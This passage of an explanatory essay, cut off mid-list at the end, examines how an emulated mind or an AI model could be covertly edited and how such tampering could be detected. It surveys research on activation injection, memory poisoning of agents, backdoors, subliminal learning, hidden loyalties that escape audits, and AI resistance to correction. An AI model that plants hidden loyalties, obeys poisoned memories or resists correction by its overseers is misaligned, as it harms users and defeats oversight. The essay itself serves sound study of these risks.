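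A model may carry a trace of the injection and still deny it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma that may explain this, in which some internal features respond to injected patterns and suppress others that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Training the model to refuse harmful requests seems also to have taught it to deny having internal states, which would explain why removing the refusals raised detection so much. The effect of wording varies between models. The text that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

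The attacks on Ruth's morning check have counterparts in these models. Zou and colleagues identified 32 attention heads, 3% to 4% of the total in each model, that influence whether the model reports a change. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Resetting the outputs of these heads to normal values suppressed the reports, even though other heads still carried information about the injection's location. When the researchers redirected the attention of one or two other heads, the models most often named the incorrect position those heads now pointed to.

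Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity before the reply, Claude more often said that it had meant the word, and invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect, so Claude was apparently checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say, and the injection had falsified that record rather than changed the checking process. People also invent reasons for a choice they never made when an experimenter swaps the photograph they chose for another, but that experiment doesn't alter their brains.

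Training improves detection, but only of tampering that resembles the training examples. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to recognise patterns made in one way. When the researchers used other methods, a trained model detected 64% to 96% of the patterns that pointed in a similar direction to the training patterns, but at most 9% of the rest. An attacker could choose one of the methods that mostly went undetected.

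Detection also didn't help the models resist. In all five models tested, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded more often after the training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering made untrained models produce gibberish, while trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma's score on maths word problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. If Ruth asked someone to make her better at noticing edits, that edit would be risky too.

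### Would a victim notice without a warning?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model that they might interfere with it, but a host that secretly edited Ruth wouldn't warn her. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes in 42% of trials with an injected concept and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept.

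Warnings also matter when someone edits a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the notes of four large open models. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at telling whether anyone had changed the notes. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half. They were no better with their own notes than with another model's, so they were probably looking for bad reasoning in general. They could often locate an inserted irrelevant step, but almost never a missing or reworded one.

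Even a fairly good detector would be hard to rely on if tampering is rare. Suppose the host interferes with Ruth on one day in 1,000, and that she does as well as the version of Gemma without refusals, catching 63.8% of interference with a false alarm on 7.3% of normal days. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

(0.001 × 0.638) / (0.001 × 0.638 + 0.999 × 0.073) ≈ 0.9%

A detector with no false alarms would avoid this problem, but 100 trials are too few to show that a model has none. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still get through 100 trials without a false alarm about one time in 20.

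As with any other edit, the host can also practise on copies of Ruth, then use on her only the injections that the copies miss. There would be many of these if Ruth resembled Gemma, which detected 258 of 500 concepts less than 32% of the time. The host might also do better by injecting late in her processing. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that success fell from 100% for injections at a model's layer 3 to an average of 37% for layers 20 to 31, apparently because late injections leave the model too little computation to turn the trace into an answer.

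### What makes the model say yes?

A model that reports an injected thought may be inferring it from its own output rather than detecting it internally. It might start writing about oceans for no reason, notice this, and infer that someone has interfered, as another reader of the conversation could. To exclude this, Lindsey required the report to come before the concept word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues excluded it more firmly by fixing the earlier reply in advance and removing the injection before asking the question. Zou and colleagues scored only the first fragment of text the model produced, before it had any output of its own to read.

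Alternatively, the injection might cause the answer directly. If it pushes the model towards "yes", the model will seem to detect it, just as a drug that made Ruth agree with everything would make her agree that someone had drugged her. Hahami and colleagues found that this happens in some models. Lindsey checked for it by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often.

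*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used stranger control questions on Qwen3 235B. In 29% of trials at one setting, the injected model said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At other layers, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the absurd claims, so a bias towards answering yes can explain only some of the results.

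Macar and colleagues tested for the bias in another way. If a pattern works by pushing the model towards "yes", its opposite should push the model towards "no". But among pairs of concepts the model detected well, the pattern leading from one concept to the other and its exact opposite both triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. Asking the model to locate the injection also helps test for the bias, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour the right position.

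The injection could still draw the model's attention to the altered sentence, whatever the question. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, ruled this out in eight open models by disturbing the activations for one of two sentences and asking simple questions about the sentences' content. The models kept answering correctly at levels of disturbance they could also locate. The disturbance was random, so it carried no meaning that could have prompted the models to pick the disturbed sentence. When shown a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it, no model gave a false alarm more than 12.6% of the time.

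Other results are much less favourable. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, made over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to tell an intervention from a sham. The models scored about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a simple classifier that read the activity of two of these models detected the intervention with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues had disturbed every layer throughout a sentence, which may have been easier to notice. In both cases, someone who can read the model's activity directly is better able to detect the intervention than someone who has to ask the model.

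A model's ability to name an injected concept may be easier to explain than its ability to detect the injection, since steering makes the model more likely to mention the concept anyway. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. If the same were true of Ruth, she might feel that something was wrong after an edit but not know which memory or value to doubt.

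Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such a sense of oddness doesn't amount to introspection. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one here too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two conditions apart even when the researchers offered both as answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, add that locating an injection may require very little self-knowledge. They disturbed one of nine sentences, and a simple classifier correctly identified it 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network, compared with 11% for guessing.

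For someone worried about tampering, whether this counts as introspection matters less, because it can be a useful warning either way. But the confusion that Singh and colleagues found would make the warning less reliable, because Ruth could mistake the effects of a strange conversation for those of an edit, or the reverse.

### Lasting changes to the parameters

An injection adds activity for a few moments and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Those parameters then process activity that doesn't fit the rest of the text, which may be how the model detects the injection. A lasting edit changes the parameters, so the resulting activity is normal for the edited network. Success at detecting injections therefore doesn't show that a model could detect fine-tuning. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model detected injections about as well when they wrongly told it that they had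 fine-tuned it, so it apparently couldn't distinguish the two kinds of change.

Models can partly describe what training has done to them. In work cited by Lindsey, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from a different model. Its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although nobody had trained it to predict that.

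But a mind can know what it is like now without knowing that it has changed. If the company made Ruth loyal to it, she would be right to describe herself as loyal, but she might wrongly add that she always had been. If her self-image changed with every edit, it would still match her values, and she would lose one of the mismatches that could have warned her.

The most thorough tests of lasting changes give the model outside help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of altered versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a small add-on that made these versions describe their own behaviour when asked. They tried the add-on on 56 other versions that had learned to hide a worrying behaviour, such as secretly favouring one country's interests, and 50 of them described it correctly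 at least some of the time. In a separate test on smaller models, fewer than 10% of reports were correct without the add-on.

The add-on was less successful with a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With it, the model reported 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the goal behind them. Models that hid their abilities reported doing so in 33% of answers when the add-on was used, but comparable models that did not hide their abilities also falsely reported it in 15.8%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that the method's success rate ranged from zero to 100% across eight fine-tuned versions of a different model.

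These models detected the changes only with the add-on, which someone with a copy of the original model had to build and attach. When Shenoy and colleagues built it from a model that already contained the hidden behaviour, correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. An edit to Ruth would likewise be harder to detect if a host made it before anyone else had a copy of her.

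Ruth remembers her life before the edit, which a fine-tuned language model usually can't. If the company changed only her loyalty, she would still remember years of taking her clients' side and how strongly she had felt about it, and she could notice that she no longer felt that way. But people often change their minds about their employers, so she might think she had grown wiser.

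## How can ordinary learning be told apart from corruption?

Ruth could be wrong about whether she has grown wiser or someone has edited her, so her friends need ways to check for themselves. A hash can show whether a fixed file has been altered, but Ruth's file changes as she learns, and learning one Portuguese word would change its hash as completely as a new personality would.

Her friends could instead trace where a change came from, compare her behaviour with her past behaviour, or ask whether she would have agreed to the change. Researchers have tried tracing and behavioural comparison on AI systems, but the evidence about agreement comes from philosophical argument.

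### Replaying her life

Replaying Ruth's recorded inputs from an old checkpoint, the nearest equivalent to Wheeler's compiler test, would show whether they lead to the Ruth who exists now. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ruth's brother keeps her code and a checkpoint from a day when he has good reason to think that nobody had altered her.
2. From then on, a recorder stores everything that enters her mind, including sights, sounds, software updates and any random numbers the program uses. Senders sign what they send, and each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so that nobody can quietly remove one later.
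3. Every hour, the company publishes a hash of her state.
4. An auditor runs the checkpoint on another machine with the recorded inputs and compares the hashes.

If the company overwrote one of Ruth's memories, the log would have no entry for the change, and the replay's hashes would differ from the published ones from then on. A treatment that Ruth had agreed to would be in the log as a signed entry, so the replay would include it. A match means that her code and the logged inputs produce exactly the state behind the published hash, however much she has changed. The company could still cheat by running an unedited copy of Ruth to produce the hashes while an edited copy took her calls, so the auditor also needs proof of which program her brother is talking to.

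Recording a year of inputs at 10 megabits per second, roughly the rate of high-quality video, would take about 39 terabytes, or two large disks. Checkpoints are much bigger. The low estimate for a simplified human brain is 1.3 petabytes per checkpoint, so saving one every day would fill 475 petabytes in a year. The auditor could keep fewer checkpoints, but would then have to replay a longer stretch to check any particular hour.

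Replaying the full year would cost about $17,500 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, and the second Ruth would have to live through the year's worst days. Spot checks cost less, but replaying a random 1% of the hours has only a 1% chance of catching a single edit.

If the company and the auditor disagree, a judge needs to replay only the hour where their hashes first differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) adapts a method for settling such disputes about AI training. The two sides compare hashes at the midpoint of the year, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and repeat this until they isolate one hour. With 8,760 hourly hashes, this takes at most 14 comparisons.

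All of this requires exact repeatability, which computers don't always provide. Suppose a machine that keeps four digits adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and gets 1000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1000.8 up to 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI calculations, split long sums among many small units, and different GPU models may add in different orders. In an emulation, a tiny difference could decide whether a neuron fires, and the replayed Ruth might soon be thinking about something else.

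*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early scheme for checking AI training, tolerated small differences between the original run and the replay, and kept them small by saving checkpoints often. But *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that a dishonest host might hide a harmful change within the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* removes the differences by recording how the first machine rounded so that the second can round the same way. It produced identical results on three types of GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters. *Hawkeye* avoids the large rounding log by reproducing the GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. This requires knowing only which GPU did the work. Ruth's state would be millions of times larger than those models, and nobody has attempted a replay on that scale.

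### Corruption through proper channels

Replay can't detect corruption that arrives as ordinary input. If the company shows Ruth forged news until she distrusts a client, the replayed Ruth will read the same news and distrust him too, and the hashes will match. A signature can prove that a call came from her brother's phone, but not that a signed article is true. So someone has to inspect the log for harmful content, and experiments on AI systems suggest that this would be difficult.

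Many AI assistants save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents so that an assistant reading one would save a false note, for example that its user always wants files sent to a certain address. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false notes meant to influence its conversation and 91.5% of those meant to influence its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5% respectively. When an assistant later retrieved a false note during a related task, it acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. During unrelated tasks this happened in at most 17% of cases, so a user who chatted about something else would probably notice nothing.

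A false memory can also produce other memories that support it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave agents with five different memory systems a single poisoned piece of text, then a series of ordinary tasks. After the researchers refined the text, it influenced at least one later task in 30% to 71% of runs. An agent that obeyed the false instruction sometimes recorded having done so, and the record became a second memory supporting the first. Something similar could happen to Ruth. If a false memory makes her snub a client, she will also remember his cold reply, which will seem to confirm the false memory. Deleting the false memory would leave her memory of the reply in place.

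Having many earlier memories gives some protection. When Yang and colleagues first filled the agents' memories with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. Ruth has decades of memories, but a host that controls what she sees can repeat a lie as often as it likes.

Much of the weakness comes from losing track of a memory's source. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which found an average success rate of about 50% for such attacks, notes that agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying their origin. A software agent could label every note with its source and reject any information about its user that came from a web page. A brain has no such labels, and people often forget where they learned something. Ruth's log could partly replace them. An auditor who suspected a particular article could replay her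 month without it and see whether she still came to distrust the client, though each article tested this way would mean creating another Ruth.

An AI model's most important inputs are its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. This was true of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

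An inspector might at least recognise those documents as strange, but in subliminal learning the data look harmless. A "teacher" model with some trait produces text unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that text acquires the trait anyway. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher had written. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none of those with a man's. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised a student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%.

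Dubiński and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depended heavily on the training method. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen models and essentially none in Ministral. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits can pass between models with different starting points and even different sizes, although researchers had thought that the teacher and student must start from the same model.

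Defenders who know about the attack may still be unable to clean the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring a target such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but other models trained on the rest still came to favour it. None of the 11 defences they tested reliably prevented this, even having another model reword every answer. In the main experiments all the data came from the biased model, and the effect weakened as the researchers mixed in clean data. Defences may also be improving. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and blocked subliminal traits without making the model worse at its task.

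These experiments don't show that a list of numbers could corrupt Ruth, whose emulated brain would learn as a biological one does. But a human could read a complete and accurate log of an AI's training, including the data that gave the AI a bad trait, and see nothing suspicious.

### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

Ruth's friends could skip the inputs and look for their effects. On her first day, they would ask her a few hundred questions and present her with staged choices, such as a dispute between a client and the company. They would repeat the test every day and look for unusual changes.

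As with a detector inside Ruth, most alarms will be false if tampering is rare. Suppose the test catches 99% of tampering and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal days, and the company tampers with Ruth on one day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, her friends would get around 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1% of alarms would be right. They would probably stop paying attention. If they already had strong grounds for suspicion, and put the chance of tampering at one in ten, an alarm would have a 92% chance of being right.

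If a second test with the same accuracy also gave an alarm, the chance would rise from 1% to about 50%, and a third alarm would raise it to 99%. But this assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. If Ruth fails the first because her brother is ill and she can't concentrate, she will probably fail the same questions again an hour later. Replaying the day would be a better second test. Her friends could ask the questions first and pay for a replay only after an alarm, which would cost around $4,800 over the 27 years instead of $480,000 for replaying every day.

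They must also decide what to compare her with. If they always use her answers from the first day, ordinary learning will eventually set off the alarm every time. If they use her answers from the previous month, the company can change her slowly. Suppose the alarm sounds when the share of disputes in which she favours the company moves by more than three percentage points in a month. The company could raise that share by two points a month, from 50% to 90% in 20 months, without setting off the alarm.

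Behavioural tests are weakest against changes that affect behaviour only in rare situations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of their data. The resulting backdoor made a model run an attacker's command when given a file path containing a certain company's name. The backdoor remained after several rounds of further training on clean data. Given 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts. It never ran the command on ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger. General tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned models scored 58.5% and a clean one scored 58.3%.

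A hidden loyalty is a subtler change, in which a model secretly promotes the interests of a particular person or group, possibly in ways nobody specified in advance. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes it from general political bias, which is fairly easy to notice because it shows up in many answers, and from a simple backdoor, which responds to a fixed phrase.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician, but only in conversations with a certain kind of user. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never in others. Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques and detected nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the highest detection rate for any technique and model was 17%.

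An auditor who tested every combination of 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 1,000 situations, with 20 conversations per combination, would need 20 million conversations. The auditor would also need an unaltered model for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full information, their smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits. Checking the training data worked better, because conversations that another model rated as highly suspicious were often poisoned. But the sample was small, and the poisoned data wasn't designed to look harmless.

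Ruth's brother would have the same difficulty. If she betrayed clients only when they were negotiating with one particular firm, he could talk to her every Sunday for years without raising the subject.

### Would she have agreed to the change?

Suppose Ruth's friends find out exactly what changed. She used to take her clients' side and now takes the company's. They still have to decide whether she was damaged or changed her mind for good reasons. They could load an old checkpoint and ask the earlier Ruth what she thinks of the change.

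But earlier selves would also reject many legitimate changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. The man asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. If earlier selves could veto changes, every mind would have to keep the opinions of its oldest checkpoint.

L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as having a first child, are transformative because they teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes critics who reply that people can learn a good deal in advance from babysitting or from other parents. But even if Ruth were well informed before the change, she would judge it by her old values.

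The later Ruth knows what the new life is like, but a successful edit would also have changed her opinion of the edit. If the company made her loyal, she may be glad that it did. Her friends could insist that only the opinion of an uncoerced later self counts, but then they would need to know which influences are coercive, and that is what they were trying to find out.

Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it is hard to compare how strongly different selves care about things. Digital minds add another problem. If the company edited Ruth early in a long life, most of her selves would share the company's values, and the company could create more such selves by copying her.

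Other philosophers look at how the change happened. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which people work towards a value they only partly understand, as when someone who can't yet appreciate wine sets out to learn. Ruth might have come to respect the company this way, by working closely with its managers and trying to see things from their side. She could then have slowed down or stopped at any point, which an overnight edit would not have let her do. But requiring aspiration would be too strict, because people also change through grief and love without setting out to.

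Alfred Mele's work on moral responsibility offers a more exact description of one kind of corruption. Mele's central example is a kind woman who worked hard to become kind, and who wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, argues that people aren't responsible for an action if four things are true:

- For years, their values ruled out even wanting to act that way.
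- They were responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, which they neither agreed to nor brought about, suddenly and radically changed their values and made the action attractive.
- Because of the change, either they can't bring themselves to do anything else, or only the implanted values enable them to.

Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view. He thought people were responsible for acting on a desire, however they came to have it, if they did so wholeheartedly and the desire fitted the rest of their character. On that view, a desire produced by a skilful edit could be more Ruth's own than one produced by a clumsy edit, because it would fit her better. That seems the wrong result for someone investigating a crime against her, even if Frankfurt was right about praise and blame.

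Mele's conditions describe a sudden edit well, but they don't settle cases where the company spreads the edit over five years or the change is small. They also don't cover a mind that had no earlier values. Mele imagines "minutelings", human bodies that are grown unconscious, given a copy of somebody's psychology, and then awake for only a minute. He takes no position on whether they would be responsible for what they did. A newly trained AI is in a similar position, because its first values all came from someone else.

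A change that bypasses a mind's powers of reflection may not be corruption. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences may bypass reflection too. People pick up attitudes from their friends and surroundings, and nobody calls all of this tampering.

Ruth could avoid some of these difficulties by saying in advance how she is willing to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such wishes preference-change preferences, and distinguish permissible changes from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that an influence can be manipulative even if its target knows about it and understands how it works. Ruth might accept arguments, novels and the company of friends, but rule out edits to her pleasure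 centres and conversations that someone had rehearsed on copies of her. Her brother would keep a signed statement of these wishes, because the company could change them too.

The statement would be hard to apply to an AI companion that learned what persuades her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such a system could gradually shift a person's preferences towards its own goals while seeming to serve their wishes. Each conversation might be of a kind she had approved, and only the log of many conversations would show that they all pushed her in the same direction.

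### Who may authorise a change?

Ruth is the obvious person to authorise changes to herself, but her later wishes may conflict with her earlier ones. Suppose her statement asks her brother to restore her if she ever becomes loyal to the company, but once she does, she begs him not to. Families of people with dementia already face this conflict when a patient's present wishes contradict earlier instructions. Ruth's brother has good reason to follow the statement if her new loyalty came from an edit, but if it came from ten years of experience, restoring her would itself be a kind of tampering.

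For an AI, resisting tampering conflicts with allowing correction. A developer may have given the AI bad values by mistake, or an employee may have hidden a loyalty in it. If the AI resists every later edit, it will protect the bad values along with the good. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training even without such resistance, and the hidden loyalties Lamerton and Roger studied escaped nearly every behavioural test, so developers can't count on finding every flaw before they lock a model's values. An AI also had no part in choosing its first values, which weakens the case for treating them as its own.

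On the other hand, a mind that accepts any edit with the right signature is only as safe as the signing key. A thief could use the key to install a loyalty, and so could the developer, which might call the edit a correction. Similarly, governments that tried to change dissidents' beliefs by force have called it treatment. If an AI is conscious, changing its values against its will might also wrong the AI, as it would wrong Ruth. The AI's objections can't show whether an edit corrects or corrupts it, because a mind that already had a hidden loyalty would object to losing it, just as a sound mind would object to acquiring one.

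The right balance probably differs between the two cases. Ruth is a copy of an adult who could refuse medical treatment even if her doctors were sure it would help, so there is a strong case for requiring her consent. For an AI whose values nobody can yet verify, the danger of making a mistake permanent seems greater. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A perfect lock on a mind's values would prevent legitimate changes as well as illegitimate ones.

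One compromise is to block secret edits but allow open ones that several parties have approved. Suppose the developer, an independent auditor and a representative of the AI each judge a proposed edit, and each has a 5% chance of approving a harmful edit and a 5% chance of rejecting a needed one.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful edit goes through | Chance that a needed correction fails |
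|---|---|---|
| One party | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring all three parties to approve an edit almost eliminates harmful edits but blocks about one needed correction in seven. Requiring two approvals reduces both kinds of mistake compared with relying on one party, as long as the parties judge independently. A developer that pays the auditor may in effect have two votes.

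## Can a mind or its friends verify what is running on a distant computer?

Ruth's brother can verify a good deal about the hosting company's computer by checking a statement signed by its processor. The statement covers the software the machine loaded at startup, and it is only as reliable as the processor's maker. A dishonest host could fake the result of any equivalent check Ruth made herself.

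Without such evidence, requiring two of three parties to approve an edit would give Ruth little protection, because the company could run a different version of her from the one they approved. Asking the company wouldn't help, since customers who want protection from a host can't take the host's word that the protection is switched on, as Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. Bursell heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware for this purpose. All the evidence on how well the hardware works comes from ordinary software and AI systems.

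### Isolation inside the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use small TEEs to guard fingerprints and secret keys. Servers have larger ones that can enclose a whole virtual machine, a computer defined in software with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

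*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's technology works. A small security processor on the chip creates a random key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the host's software. A circuit encrypts data with that key when they leave the chip for main memory and decrypts them when they return. If Ruth ran in such a machine, an administrator who copied its memory would get only encrypted data.

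Encryption alone wouldn't prevent tampering, because the company still controls where each piece of Ruth is stored in physical memory. On Monday it could copy an encrypted page of memory that includes her opinion of a client, and on Friday put the copy back. The page would decrypt correctly, and that part of Ruth would revert to its Monday state.

To prevent this, the chip keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and where in that machine's memory the page belongs. It blocks the company from writing to a page that Ruth's machine owns. If the company reassigns the page, the chip marks it as unaccepted, and Ruth's software gets an error the next time it tries to use the page. The software should then shut down. This protects a running machine from having old pages swapped in, but it doesn't stop the company from restarting all of Ruth from an old checkpoint.

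### From a hash to a signed report

Her brother still needs evidence that the company has put her in a TEE and loaded the right software there. Remote attestation provides this evidence in five steps.

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes each page it loads. If c is the hash of a page's contents and a is its address, the running total after page n is essentially d[n] = H(d[n-1], c[n], a[n]), where H is the hash function. Even loading the same pages in a different order changes the final value.
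2. **Binding.** The brother's laptop sends a fresh random number. Ruth's software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one inside the TEE, and asks for a report that covers both the random number and the public key.
3. **Signing.** The security processor signs the report with a private key that it derives from secrets fixed in the chip at the factory and from the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software.
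4. **Checking the signature.** The laptop downloads certificates from AMD. AMD's root key vouches for a key for that family of processors, which vouches for the key of this particular chip.
5. **Checking the contents.** The laptop confirms that the final hash is the expected one, that the firmware is recent, that debugging is off, and that the report covers the right random number and public key.

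The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report. Under the replay scheme, the company could show auditors an unedited Ruth while an edited one took her calls. The public key in the report prevents this because, if the brother encrypts his call with it, only the software that holds the matching private key can answer.

The brother also has to know what hash to expect. He can calculate it from published software, but only if everyone who builds that software from its source code gets exactly the same file. Even a different date stamp in the file would change the hash. He could also sign the expected hash in advance and give it to the company, so that the security processor refuses to start anything else.

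The hash covers only what the machine loads at launch, and Ruth's memories and values would normally be loaded later, from a disk. The launched software would have to check them itself, for example by requiring the brother's signature on her checkpoint. He would need to read the source code, or trust somebody who had, to know that the software makes this check.

### What the brother has to trust

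Attestation lets the brother stop relying on the honesty of the company's administrators and the security of their software. Asad and colleagues explain that he must still trust several other things:

- AMD must have built the chip without a back door and kept its root keys safe.
- The security processor's firmware must have no flaw that an attacker can exploit.
- The methods of encryption, hashing and signing must be sound.
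- Ruth's own software must be sound, because the TEE protects a flawed program just as it protects a good one.
- Whoever has the running machine in their possession must not attack the chip or its wiring with laboratory equipment.

The last condition is a problem because the company whose software the brother distrusts usually owns the building too. He must also trust the laptop that does the checking. Even if all the conditions hold, the company can switch Ruth off or refuse to run her. It can also see when her machine pauses and how long operations take, which may reveal something about what she is doing.

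### Protecting a mind on AI chips

An emulation would probably run on GPUs, as AI models do. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied how NVIDIA extends a TEE to its H100 GPU. The GPU needs a TEE on an ordinary processor to provide the protection, and the two encrypt the data that pass between them. Each GPU has a unique identity key burned in at the factory and can sign its own report.

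The GPU can read the data in its memory, since it has to calculate with them, and an internal firewall keeps the host out. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu and colleagues had to work out what many components do from patents and the messages passing between the chips. The brother would be trusting a design that outside experts can only partly inspect.

Published descriptions conflict over whether the newer Blackwell generation of GPUs adds memory encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, although its researchers couldn't obtain a chip to test. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang, who worked with Blackwell chips, describe the memory as firewalled but not encrypted. The difference would matter most if an attacker could probe the hardware.

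Confidential computing slows AI models only slightly if engineers configure it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the loss of speed by comparing the same server with the protection on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a language model, well configured | about 1–3% |
| Running a language model, badly configured | 30–40% |
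| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% when running language models on a faster Blackwell chip. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their main tests. In both studies, the delay came from moving data between chips, while calculation inside a GPU ran at almost full speed. An emulation whose neurons constantly signalled from one GPU to another might therefore lose more than a language model.

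Size is a harder problem. A simplified human brain would need at least 1.3 petabytes, and the GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested each have 183 gigabytes of usable memory. If all of Ruth had to fit in GPU memory, she would need about 7,100 GPUs, or nearly 900 servers with eight each. The largest group that Yin and Wang's system protected was one server with eight GPUs. Within such a group, a customer could verify the processors and GPUs but not the host's software that sets up the connections between the GPUs. Ruth's servers would also have to check one another's reports before exchanging any part of her.

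### An agent whose makers locked themselves out

In October 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, used a TEE to give an AI agent sole control of a Twitter account. The agent, called TEE_HEE, went online on 29 October, according to *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024), a post by Phala, the company whose software it ran on. The makers wanted to prove that no human was writing the agent's posts. They could not prove this by promising to forget the account's password, because people cannot forget things on purpose.

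Nous Research describes how the makers handed over the account:

1. They gave the program, which was running in an Intel TEE, the passwords to an email account and a Twitter account.
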